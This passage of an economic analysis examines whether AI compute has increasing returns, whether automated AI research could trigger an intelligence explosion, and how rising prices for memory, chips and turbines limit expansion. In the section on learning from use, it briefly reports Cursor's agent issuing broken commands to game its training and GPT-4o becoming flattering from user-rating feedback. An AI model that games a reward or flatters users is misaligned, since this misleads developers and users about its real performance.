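Doubling both would multiply output by 2.8 if $c$ were 0.5 and by 2.4 if it were 0.25. Any positive $c$ gives increasing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest a value around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

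### How far the exchange goes

A developer can use more training compute to save inference compute, either by training a small model on more text than the Chinchilla law recommends or by training it on the outputs of a larger model. It can also save training compute by having the model search through possible answers, take many samples or write out intermediate reasoning, all of which use more inference compute.

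The refitted Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of how far extra training text alone can make up for a smaller model. The computation needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. The table starts from Chinchilla and shows the training compute that smaller models would need to reach the same loss, assuming enough fresh text.

| Parameters and running cost | Training compute | Implied $c$ for this step |
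|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | |
| 1/2 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 1/4 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| about 1/6.5 | unlimited | 0 |

The first halving of the running cost takes few resources, the second takes many, and after that the gains soon stop. So $c = 1$ is an average over a limited range, and reducing the running cost beyond that range requires other techniques.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds repeated sampling to the calculation. A smaller model uses less compute per attempt but is less likely to succeed, so a developer who plans to make many attempts has to choose the model's size and the number of attempts together. The best model turns out to be substantially smaller than the Chinchilla law implies, and trained on more text for its size. The result persisted after the researchers fine-tuned the models.

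Extra inference can't always make up for less training. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies a simplified model in which a system generates several answers and a reward model picks one. In this model, adding inference compute helps more than adding training if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

Erdil and Besiroglu say that the exchange typically works over only a few orders of magnitude, even with several techniques combined. This limits how far the ratio of training to inference compute can move, but it doesn't by itself prevent increasing returns for an operator that expands both. Suppose $c = 1$ and the ratio has to stay between 0.1 and 10. An operator starts with one unit of each and an output of 1. Multiplying inference compute by ten raises output to 10 and lowers the ratio to 0.1. The operator can then exchange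 inference compute for training compute until it has ten units of training and one of inference, which keeps output at 10 and raises the ratio to 10. Multiplying inference compute by ten again gives ten units of each and an output of 100. The ratio stays within the permitted range throughout, and the operator can repeat these steps.

A firmer limit is that each unit of output needs some minimum amount of compute. If output rose faster than compute forever, compute per unit would fall towards zero, and a large enough operator would produce original tokens with less than one arithmetic operation each. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect that, beyond some amount of training compute, a model gets no better at a given task. Additional chips can then only run more copies of it, so returns are constant again.

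Nobody knows how far away that point is. A model with 50 billion parameters uses about 100 billion operations per token, so 36 halvings would bring the count close to one. The real minimum for useful work is surely much higher, and it will differ between tasks such as sorting emails and designing a chip.

### The same exchange with diminishing returns

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* uses a similar trade-off, in which doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged, but concludes that returns diminish. The two results are compatible because Erdil and Besiroglu measure the total work done by all copies, while *Meek Models* measures a single model's loss and benchmark performance. If doubling both kinds of compute has the same effect as quadrupling training compute, the loss formula in *Meek Models* implies that the reducible loss falls by only 19%.

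The increasing returns can also disappear when all the copies work on one problem. With a parallelization penalty λ, progress is proportional to $(IT^c)^{\lambda}$, so doubling both kinds of compute multiplies progress by $2^{\lambda(1+c)}$. If $c$ is 1, this factor is exactly 2 when λ is 0.5, and returns are increasing if λ is higher and decreasing if it is lower. Falling prices would also reduce the gain for an operator that sells its output, but Erdil and Besiroglu leave this effect out of their analysis.

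In an extension of the model, AI makes more chips. Half of the chips train models and half run them, the running chips produce new chips, and training compute accumulates over time. With $c = 1$ and both stocks starting at 1, the equations are

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}KT, \qquad \frac{dT}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}K,$$

where $K$ is the stock of chips. They have an exact solution, $T = \tan(t/4 + \pi/4)$ and $K = (1 + T^2)/2$, and both quantities become infinite at $t = \pi$. Without further training, the stock of chips would grow only 4.8-fold in that time. Infinity here just means that the model stops being valid. Erdil and Besiroglu call the assumptions unrealistic, including chips that never wear out and output proportional to the number of AI workers.

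### Learning by doing

Production itself can also add to knowledge. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. The formula for such an *experience curve* is

$$c_n = c_1 n^{-b}, \qquad \text{learning rate} = 1 - 2^{-b},$$

where $c_n$ is the cost of the $n$th unit. A learning rate of 20% corresponds to $b = 0.32$. If the first unit costs \$100, later ones cost:

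| Units built so far | Cost of the latest unit |
|---|---|
| 1 | \$100 |
| 2 | \$80 |
| 4 | \$64 |
| 8 | \$51 |
| 1,024 | \$10.70 |
| 1,048,576 | \$1.15 |

A factory that makes the same number of units every year takes longer to double its cumulative output each time. If each doubling cuts unit cost by 20%, the cost falls by 20% from the end of the first year to the end of the second, but by only 3% from the end of the tenth to the end of the eleventh.

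Learning by doing also favours scale. An operator that has always produced twice as much as its rival, and has not shared what it learned, has unit costs 20% lower, so it needs only 1.6 times the inputs to produce twice the output.

The economist Kenneth Arrow based a theory of growth on learning by doing in 1962. One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour of work rose by about 2% a year for fifteen years with no significant new investment. Jones notes that long-run growth in income per person depends on population growth in Arrow's model, much as it does in models with deliberate research.

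### What the curves measure

The price per watt of solar panels, the best-known modern case, has fallen by roughly 20 to 25% with each doubling of cumulative capacity since the 1970s. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik found a rate of about 20% for lithium-ion battery cells between 1992 and 2016. The average price of a battery pack was \$108 per kilowatt-hour in BloombergNEF's 2025 survey, 8% less than the year before. It rose in 2022 because lithium and other materials became more expensive, and experience in assembling batteries does little to lower the price of materials.

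Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated an average learning rate of 20% for memory chips between 1974 and 1992. Companies learned about three times as much from making another chip as from a competitor making one, and little of what they learned carried over to the next generation of chips. Preliminary estimates by Pinelopi Goldberg and colleagues in 2024 suggest that learning by doing in semiconductors is smaller than commonly believed, though a good deal of it spreads between countries.

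All these rates are correlations, and they probably exaggerate how much producers learn from production. If outside research lowers costs by 10.6% a year while cumulative output doubles every two years, a chart of cost against cumulative output will show a 20% learning rate, even if nobody has learned anything from production. When Béla Nagy and colleagues compared forecasting formulas on 62 technologies in 2013, Wright's formula did only slightly better than one that assumed costs fall at a steady rate over time. Lower prices also increase sales, so causation can run the other way.

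The Second World War provides a cleaner test of learning by doing, because governments ordered aircraft and ships to meet military need, not in response to falling prices. François Lafond and colleagues attributed roughly half of the fall in the cost of military products to experience and half to a trend that would have continued anyway. If the same split applied to a technology whose cost had fallen 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, a doubling would by itself lower costs by about 11%.

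Trancik and others traced the fall in solar-module costs between 1980 and 2012 to changes in materials, efficiency and factory size. Research and development contributed most, and larger factories became nearly as important after 2001. Research in chemistry and materials accounted for more than half of the fall in battery costs. An AI that acquired factories and only ran them would probably miss much of the improvement that learning curves seem to imply.

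### Whether AI systems learn from use

A language model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, so answering questions does not by itself make the model better at answering later ones. Learning by doing happens only if the developer trains a new version on data from that use, or if the system keeps notes outside its weights.

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, provides some of the clearest evidence. Its autocomplete model handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025, and the company repeatedly retrained it on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. In March 2026 Cursor reported using the same approach for its coding agent, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison test run on users, the retrained agent's edits stayed in their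 code about 2% more often.

Feedback from users can also teach a model the wrong behaviour, and it is a much less reliable measure of success than a factory's count of defects. Cursor's agent learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded those attempts instead of penalising them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and later said that a training signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed.

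Agents can also learn from written notes, without retraining. In 2025 Qizheng Zhang and colleagues had agents build a written playbook from their successes and failures, which raised average performance on agent tasks by 10.6% over strong alternatives. Such a playbook is nonrival too, so any number of copies of an agent can read it.

None of this gives a learning rate, because the Cursor figures compare one version with another, and no developer has published performance against cumulative use while holding research and training compute constant. The Chinchilla law has the same form as a learning curve, with each doubling of the training text cutting the data term of the loss by 22% in the refit. But the law describes training on varied web text, and a model's daily work may be far more repetitive.

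A thousand copies collect as much experience in a day as one copy does in nearly three years, and a single update can pass all of it on to every copy. But if the copies spend the day fixing similar bugs, the thousandth may learn very little that the first hundred didn't.

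## Research that improves AI: software alone, or every sector together

AI systems that do AI research can help build a better system, which may then do the research better still. Progress doesn't necessarily accelerate, though, because new ideas also tend to get harder to find.

### How much harder each idea is to find

Economists usually describe research with the formula

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \delta R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

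The left-hand side is the growth rate of a technology $A$, such as the efficiency of algorithms. $R$ is research effort, λ is the parallelization penalty and δ is a constant. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling $A$ halves its growth rate unless research effort increases.

This effect can be strong. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping the density of computer chips doubling every two years took about 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research on crop yields and medicine had also become less productive.

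Growth stays steady when rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, which happens when

$$\lambda g_R = \beta g_A, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}.$$

Here $g_R$ and $g_A$ are the growth rates of research effort and of the technology. The ratio $r = g_A/g_R$, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times the technology doubles each time research effort doubles. Chip density grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7%, so $r$ was about 5. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has grown by more than 4% a year since the 1930s and productivity by less than 2%, so $r$ has been below one half.

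Denser chips didn't create more chip researchers, so even an $r$ of 5 produced only steady growth. If AI does all the research, twice as efficient an algorithm lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. $R$ then grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to

$$A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises over time if λ is greater than β, that is, if $r$ is above one. If $r$ is 0.5, doubling the number of AI researchers yields only half a doubling of algorithmic efficiency, and progress slows. In this conventional model, Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* therefore argues, historical growth rates are enough to infer whether the loop would explode.

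### AI does all the research, on fixed chips

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large an AI research workforce could be. The co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

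A workforce that large might speed up research at once, but research would keep accelerating only if $r$ were above one. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of $r$ for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. The uncertainty ranges together span 0.38 to 3.2, and only the one for language models is entirely above one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also concludes that software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. An estimate from computer chess is lower, at 0.83.

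To estimate how fast progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, provided $r$ stays the same and nothing else slows progress. The formula reaches infinity about two months later, so it must fail before then.

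The 17-month figure depends on an unusual value of λ, 1.40, which means that researchers working in parallel help one another more than they duplicate one another's work, the opposite of a parallelization penalty. Progress accelerates or not depending on $r$, the ratio of λ to β, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them. If both were half as large, $r$ would be the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months instead of 17.

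Chan and colleagues also give reasons why $r$ could be wrong. The data come from years when compute grew rapidly, so some gains attributed to software may have depended on larger training runs. If so, $r$ would be lower with chips held fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, so the true $r$ could be higher. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting authors of published papers, which is a poor proxy for work inside companies.

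Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, questions the mathematical form as well. Growth can be faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity at any particular date. This happens, for example, if

$$\dot A = A\log A,$$

where the growth rate is $\log A$ and keeps rising as $A$ grows. Reaching infinity in finite time requires the *generation time*, the time it takes to go once round the loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero.

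Ord's point applies to the 17-month calculation. At ten times today's speed, software quality doubles about every two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. If training time stayed the same, each new model would have to be about a hundred times as good as the last, by this measure, to keep up that pace. A developer could shorten each cycle by repeatedly improving the same model after pre-training, though nobody knows how much improvement that allows.

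### People still do some of the research

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, drops the assumption that AI does all the research. In its model, *capability* is the share α of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. The model holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 2,000 more. If AI becomes able to do every task but no more efficient, the laboratory can only spread the same chips over more tasks. It still has 3,000 researchers' worth of labour, so its research output can at most triple.

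Greater efficiency adds AI labour, but the tasks left to people then hold research back. With $L$ human researchers, research output can't exceed

$$L(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)},$$

however efficient the AI becomes. At the σ of 0.61 used in the model, this ceiling is about 6 times what the researchers could do alone if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do nine tenths.

An explosion therefore requires two returns to be above one. Each doubling of research effort has to more than double both the ceiling and the AI labour that the chips provide. The lower of the two returns determines whether growth accelerates in the long run.

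| | Baseline | Median of simulations | Middle 95% of simulations | Share above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the 200,000 simulations, which draw their inputs from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against treating this share as a probability.

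The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, which doubled every 131 days after 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. It then assumes that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over 60% of the working hours still left to people. The 60% comes from the lengths of only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. Research projects can last for months, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond these tasks.

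The calculation estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the logarithm of yearly growth in efficiency (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). The figure for efficiency growth is a weighted average of four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17 in logarithmic units. Leaving out the lowest would raise the returns from 1.07 to about 1.26. Uncertainty about efficiency growth affects the result more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

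The lowest estimate, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, counts only the improvements that work equally well at any scale of training. It is hard to dismiss because those may be the relevant improvements if chips are fixed. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found so many improvements that work best at large scale because their training runs were growing. A developer with fixed chips would have more reason to look for methods that work at small scale.

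The most important omission from Tadepalli's model is experimental compute. The AI researchers in the model never have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu's work suggests that a shortage of chips for experiments could stop an explosion if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. The efficiency returns are so close to one that even a milder correction matters. Counting experimental compute as a research input raises the growth of inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15 and lowers the efficiency returns to 0.8.

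Other omissions could make an explosion look less likely than it is. In the model, people always keep some tasks, so it doesn't cover full automation. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient at that task.

### Why several sectors can succeed where one stalls

If chips stay fixed, all the acceleration has to come from software. If AI also does research on chips, better chip designs make it possible to run more AI researchers, which can then improve both software and chips.

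Let $A$ be the efficiency of algorithms and $H$ the computing power a chip provides, so that AI research effort is proportional to $AH$. Suppose the yearly addition to each of them is proportional to

$$(AH)^{0.6}.$$

If only $A$ can grow, 1% more $A$ raises the yearly addition to $A$ by 0.6%. The addition grows more slowly than $A$, so the growth rate falls. If both $A$ and $H$ are 1% higher, the yearly addition to each rises by about 1.2%, and growth accelerates, which neither sector could achieve alone. The AI researchers have to divide their time between the sectors, but a constant split slows progress by a constant factor and doesn't change whether it accelerates.

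*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a network of sectors. Progress or automation in one area of research makes research in other areas more productive, which creates a technological feedback loop. There is also an economic feedback loop, because a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

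The test uses a table, or matrix, of elasticities. Each entry is the percentage by which the yearly addition to one stock rises when another stock is 1% larger. For the example with algorithms and chips, the matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, is 1.2. Growth accelerates when this number exceeds one. The same test works when the sectors differ, or when one of the stocks is machines rather than ideas.

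Machines help because they don't become harder to copy, whereas ideas become harder to find. By the replication argument, a second set of chips does as much work as the first, so a loop in which AI output pays for chips avoids the drag from β. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could accelerate AI progress even if the software loop were too weak to do so. They assume that yearly additions to compute and data rise in proportion to output.

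Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. It assumes that AI does all software research and that automation in the other sectors reaches only 5%, and its growth becomes infinite within six years. They also find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent an explosion as long as AI takes them over fast enough. The six-year timing depends on calibrating the model to historical trends while assuming fully automated software research, and real factories and robots would have to expand fast enough to match it.

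Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough, subjective odds that each feedback loop could keep AI progress accelerating by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops with higher odds tend to be slower, since a developer can use better software almost immediately, whereas new chip designs and factories can take years. A balanced expansion may therefore be more likely to keep accelerating, but at a slower pace.

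The economic loop also requires AI to be useful outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI may get better first at tasks a computer can check, such as making code run faster. Software would then improve rapidly while the rest of the economy gained little, so there would be less money for chips than the multi-sector models imply.

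### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the strength of the software loop from recent data. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about seven points, and they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the loop to sustain itself, a seven-point gain would therefore have to triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

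They compare this threshold with what Anthropic's engineers report. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Engineers surveyed for a later Anthropic report said AI made them about four times as productive, a gain of 9% per point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive.

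The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point. Research also speeds up by less than engineers' productivity rises, because it needs chips too.

But the threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that were right and the other figures stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and the loop would be above it according to the engineers' reports. Faster recent growth in research effort would raise the threshold, and OpenAI's rapidly growing use of AI for internal coding suggests that effort may have accelerated. The 9% figure is therefore weak evidence that the loop is still below the threshold.

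There is better evidence that the loop is getting stronger. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development done largely by AI on its own, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. They conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They base this on Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, so it isn't independent confirmation.

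Returns can also fall quickly when agents work alone. METR gave agents a budget to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars, while the returns to paying people fell much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run, but they fit a pattern in which AI quickly finds the easy improvements and then needs people for the rest.

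This could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, a period of acceleration that ends when AI has made all the improvements it is good at making. For example, if a program already runs at half the speed its hardware allows, AI can at most double that speed.

### The assumptions behind the different results

The models also use different tests for an explosion, and some describe the present while others describe a future in which AI does far more of the research.

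| | Chips | Research that AI can do | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Fixed | A rising share, never all | Growth accelerates and, in this model, reaches infinity |
| Chan and colleagues, 17-month calculation | Fixed | All of it | Progress becomes ten times as fast |
| Cunningham and colleagues, calibration | Fixed | What AI can do now | Growth is faster when AI is better |
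| Davidson and colleagues, simulation | Able to grow with output | All software research, with 5% automation elsewhere | Growth reaches infinity |

A feedback loop that is too weak to cause an explosion today could still cause one after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues measure how much each improvement in current systems increases research effort, and they expect that increase to grow. Chan and colleagues' calculation starts only when AI can do all the research, so every gain in software quality adds in full to research effort.

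All of the models build on the same basic formula for research, and several use the same estimates of algorithmic progress and staff growth. Basil Halperin, Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek each worked on two of the papers. Agreement among the models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

The two cases differ most in whether the supply of chips can grow. If the supply is fixed, a shortage of compute for experiments could stop an explosion that the software-only calculations predict. Spending output on more chips can relieve that shortage, but a developer that needs more chips for each further advance can't keep accelerating faster than it can get them.

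## What each further bundle costs to acquire

With constant returns to scale, the hundredth bundle of inputs produces as much as the first, but it may cost more to buy. Suppose every bundle yields 100 units of output, and expansion pushes the price of a bundle from \$1 million to \$3 million. Each unit of output then costs \$30,000 instead of \$10,000, although the production function hasn't changed. A plot of output against spending would therefore show diminishing returns, even though output is still proportional to the number of bundles.

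### Why the next bundle costs more

When each further bundle of inputs costs more than the last, economists say the inputs have a *rising supply price*. One cause is that the cheapest suppliers sell out first. A company builds its first data centre beside a power station with spare capacity, and a later one where it has to pay for a new transmission line. Jacob Viner argued in 1931 that even an industry that grows by replicating its plants will tend to raise the prices of the labour and materials it buys. In a 1950 note he added that a growing industry has to draw inputs away from other industries, which don't usually release them in the proportions it needs. For example, if phone makers cut production, they free memory chips but no power plants.

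This matters more for larger buyers. A company that buys a thousand chips hardly affects their price, but an industry that buys much of the world's memory raises the price for everyone else who uses it. Joan Robinson made a related complaint in 1941, that economists had confused the growth of one industry with the growth of the whole economy on a fixed amount of land.

A large buyer that pushes up the price by buying more also pays more for the units it was already buying. Suppose suppliers will provide 100 chips at \$10,000 each, but want \$10,050 each to provide 101. The buyer's total cost rises from \$1,000,000 to \$1,015,050, so the last chip adds \$15,050, about one and a half times its price. Robinson popularised the word *monopsony* for a market with a single buyer. Such a buyer purchases less than many small buyers would in total, because each small buyer could ignore its own effect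 on the price.

A buyer could avoid the extra cost by negotiating a separate price with each seller, and secrecy helps with that. Companies often look for data-centre sites under code names because a famous buyer can drive up prices, according to *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), an article from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Buying quickly can cost extra even where buying slowly would not. Economists model this with *convex adjustment costs*, which rise more than proportionally with the amount added each year. Suppose that adding $I$ bundles in a year costs an extra $I^2/2$ million dollars in overtime, rushed deliveries and mistakes. Adding ten bundles then costs an extra \$50 million if the buyer does it in one year, but \$10 million if it spreads them evenly over five. The buyer stops paying this premium once it stops growing, whereas a premium caused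 by scarce suppliers lasts as long as demand stays high.

Edith Penrose argued in a 1959 book that a firm's management limits how fast it can grow, but not how large it can eventually become. In her view, only managers who already know the firm can plan its expansion, and newcomers have to work alongside them before they can do the same. If each experienced manager can train one newcomer a year, the team can at most double each year, whatever salaries the firm offers.

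An AI that copied its own weights would avoid much of this training, though the copies would still have to learn how a particular site, contractor or power company works. Inexperience already slows data-centre construction. McEntush writes that many of the new developers applying to connect to the Texas grid have never plugged in an AI chip.

### How many bundles a large buyer acquires

A simple model shows how a rising price limits acquisition. Let the price of a bundle depend on the number acquired, $q$:

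$$p = a\,q^{1/\varepsilon}.$$

Here $a$ is the price when the buyer takes one bundle. The *supply elasticity*, ε, is the percentage rise in the quantity supplied when the price rises by one percent. The total outlay is $pq$, so one more bundle adds

$$\frac{d(pq)}{dq} = \left(1+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)p.$$

If ε is 2, this marginal outlay is 1.5 times the price, as in the example with the chips.

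Let each bundle be worth a constant amount $v$ to the buyer, as it would be with constant returns if every unit of output were equally valuable. The buyer keeps adding bundles until the marginal outlay reaches $v$, which happens at

$$q^{*} = \left(\frac{v}{(1+1/\varepsilon)\,a}\right)^{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose ε is 2, $a$ is \$1 million and $v$ is \$15 million. The buyer acquires 100 bundles at \$10 million each. Another bundle would be worth more than its price, but less than it would add to the total outlay. The buyer therefore stops at a finite quantity even though returns never diminish. If $v$ doubles to \$30 million, the buyer acquires 400 bundles at \$20 million each, so the quantity quadruples and the outlay rises eightfold.

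Given time, suppliers can build factories and train staff, so ε grows. The table keeps $a$ at \$1 million and $v$ at \$15 million.

| ε | Marginal outlay divided by price | Bundles acquired | Price per bundle | Doubling $v$ multiplies the quantity by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.03 | \$1.4 million | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.2 | \$5 million | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 7.5 | \$7.5 million | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 100 | \$10 million | 4 |
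| 4 | 1.25 | 20,700 | \$12 million | 16 |

At an ε of 0.1, even a buyer that values bundles at 15 times the starting price adds almost nothing. At an ε of 4, the same buyer expands about 20,000-fold. As ε grows without limit, the price stays at \$1 million and the model no longer gives a stopping point. A rising price therefore limits an AI in a hurry much more than one that can wait.

The table assumes a single large buyer. If many small buyers compete, they bid the price up to $v$. With ε at 0.1, they would pay 15 times the starting price for each bundle and get only 31% more bundles.

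Increasing returns can also leave the buyer with no reason to stop buying. With ε at 2, the total outlay grows as $q^{1.5}$, so doubling the number of bundles costs about 2.8 times as much. If each doubling multiplies the bundles' total value by more than 2.8, value eventually outgrows the outlay. In the train-once model, that requires $c$ to be above 0.5. Erdil and Besiroglu's suggested value of about 1 would meet this condition, but only while their assumptions hold and extra output keeps its value.

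A bundle contains inputs with different supply elasticities. If the buyer acquires them in fixed proportions, the elasticity for the whole bundle is given by

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon} = \sum_i \frac{s_i}{\varepsilon_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the share of spending that goes to input $i$. Suppose half of the spending goes to an input with an ε of 10 and half to one with an ε of 0.5. The elasticity for the bundle is then 0.95, much closer to that of the scarce input. As the scarce input becomes more expensive, its share of spending rises and lowers the elasticity further.

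### Spending on chips and memory

The largest buyers raised their spending plans during 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares four companies' capital spending plans for the year as they stood in January and in October.

| | January plan | October plan |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | \$200 billion | \$220 billion |
| Google | \$175–185 billion | \$195–205 billion |
| Meta | \$115–135 billion | \$135–145 billion |
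| Microsoft | over \$140 billion (estimate) | \$170 billion |
| Total | over \$640 billion | \$720–740 billion |

The four spent over \$210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. In July, Microsoft had planned to spend \$175 billion, but it cut the figure because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies will spend up to \$1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That estimate implies they would spend about \$163 billion more cash than they take in, so they would have to draw on savings or outside finance.

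But spending has grown faster than the quantity of equipment. DRAM, the working memory of computers, provides the clearest evidence. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier while shipments were about 4% higher, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Average revenue per unit therefore rose about 4.5-fold. If the whole change came from buyers bidding for more memory, the supply elasticity over that year was about 0.03. The true figure may be higher, because makers also shifted production towards more expensive kinds of memory, but supply clearly responded very little.

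TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take up 47% of the capital spending of large cloud companies in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending grows by half. Spending on everything else would therefore fall by about 9% in 2027. The forecast may well be too high, but it shows how spending on one scarce input can take up all of a budget's growth.

Some of the extra memory comes from other buyers. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that makers of consumer electronics are struggling to absorb the higher prices. If they buy less as a result, AI companies can get more memory even if total production doesn't increase.

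AI developers can also change the proportions of the bundle. The chip designer Nvidia is reportedly considering eight layers of memory instead of twelve for its planned Rubin Ultra processor. The same supply of memory could then support 50% more processors, each with a third less memory, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026). Each unit of memory would cost 10 to 20% more, because the shorter stack spreads the cost of its base over fewer layers.

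Processors have also become more expensive to rent. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rental prices have risen since the start of 2026 by 160% for Nvidia's H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the older H100, although rents normally fall as a chip ages. Andreessen Horowitz, which publicized the figures, invests in AI and so has an interest in showing strong demand.

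Price levels are also uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of actual rentals, at \$2.74 an hour in mid-October, with a median advertised price of \$3.53. However, such differences in measurement are unlikely to explain a 160% increase.

### Queues for power

Gas turbines are scarce as well. The average wait for a turbine grew from about two years in 2021 to almost five by 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*, and average prices rose from roughly \$2,000 to \$3,000 per kilowatt in six months. By July 2026 the manufacturer GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026).

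Ehsan (2026), in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*, attributes the increase in turbine prices to AI, though other buyers also add to demand. Only about a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers operate data centres, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло \$197 млрд* (2026). That share probably understates AI's effect on demand, because power companies also buy turbines to supply data centres.

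An AI company probably loses more money waiting for a turbine than it spends buying one. At \$3,000 per kilowatt, turbines for a gigawatt cost \$3 billion, while the chips that use the power cost tens of billions. A 50% rise in turbine prices adds little to the price of the bundle, but a missing turbine can leave all the other inputs idle.

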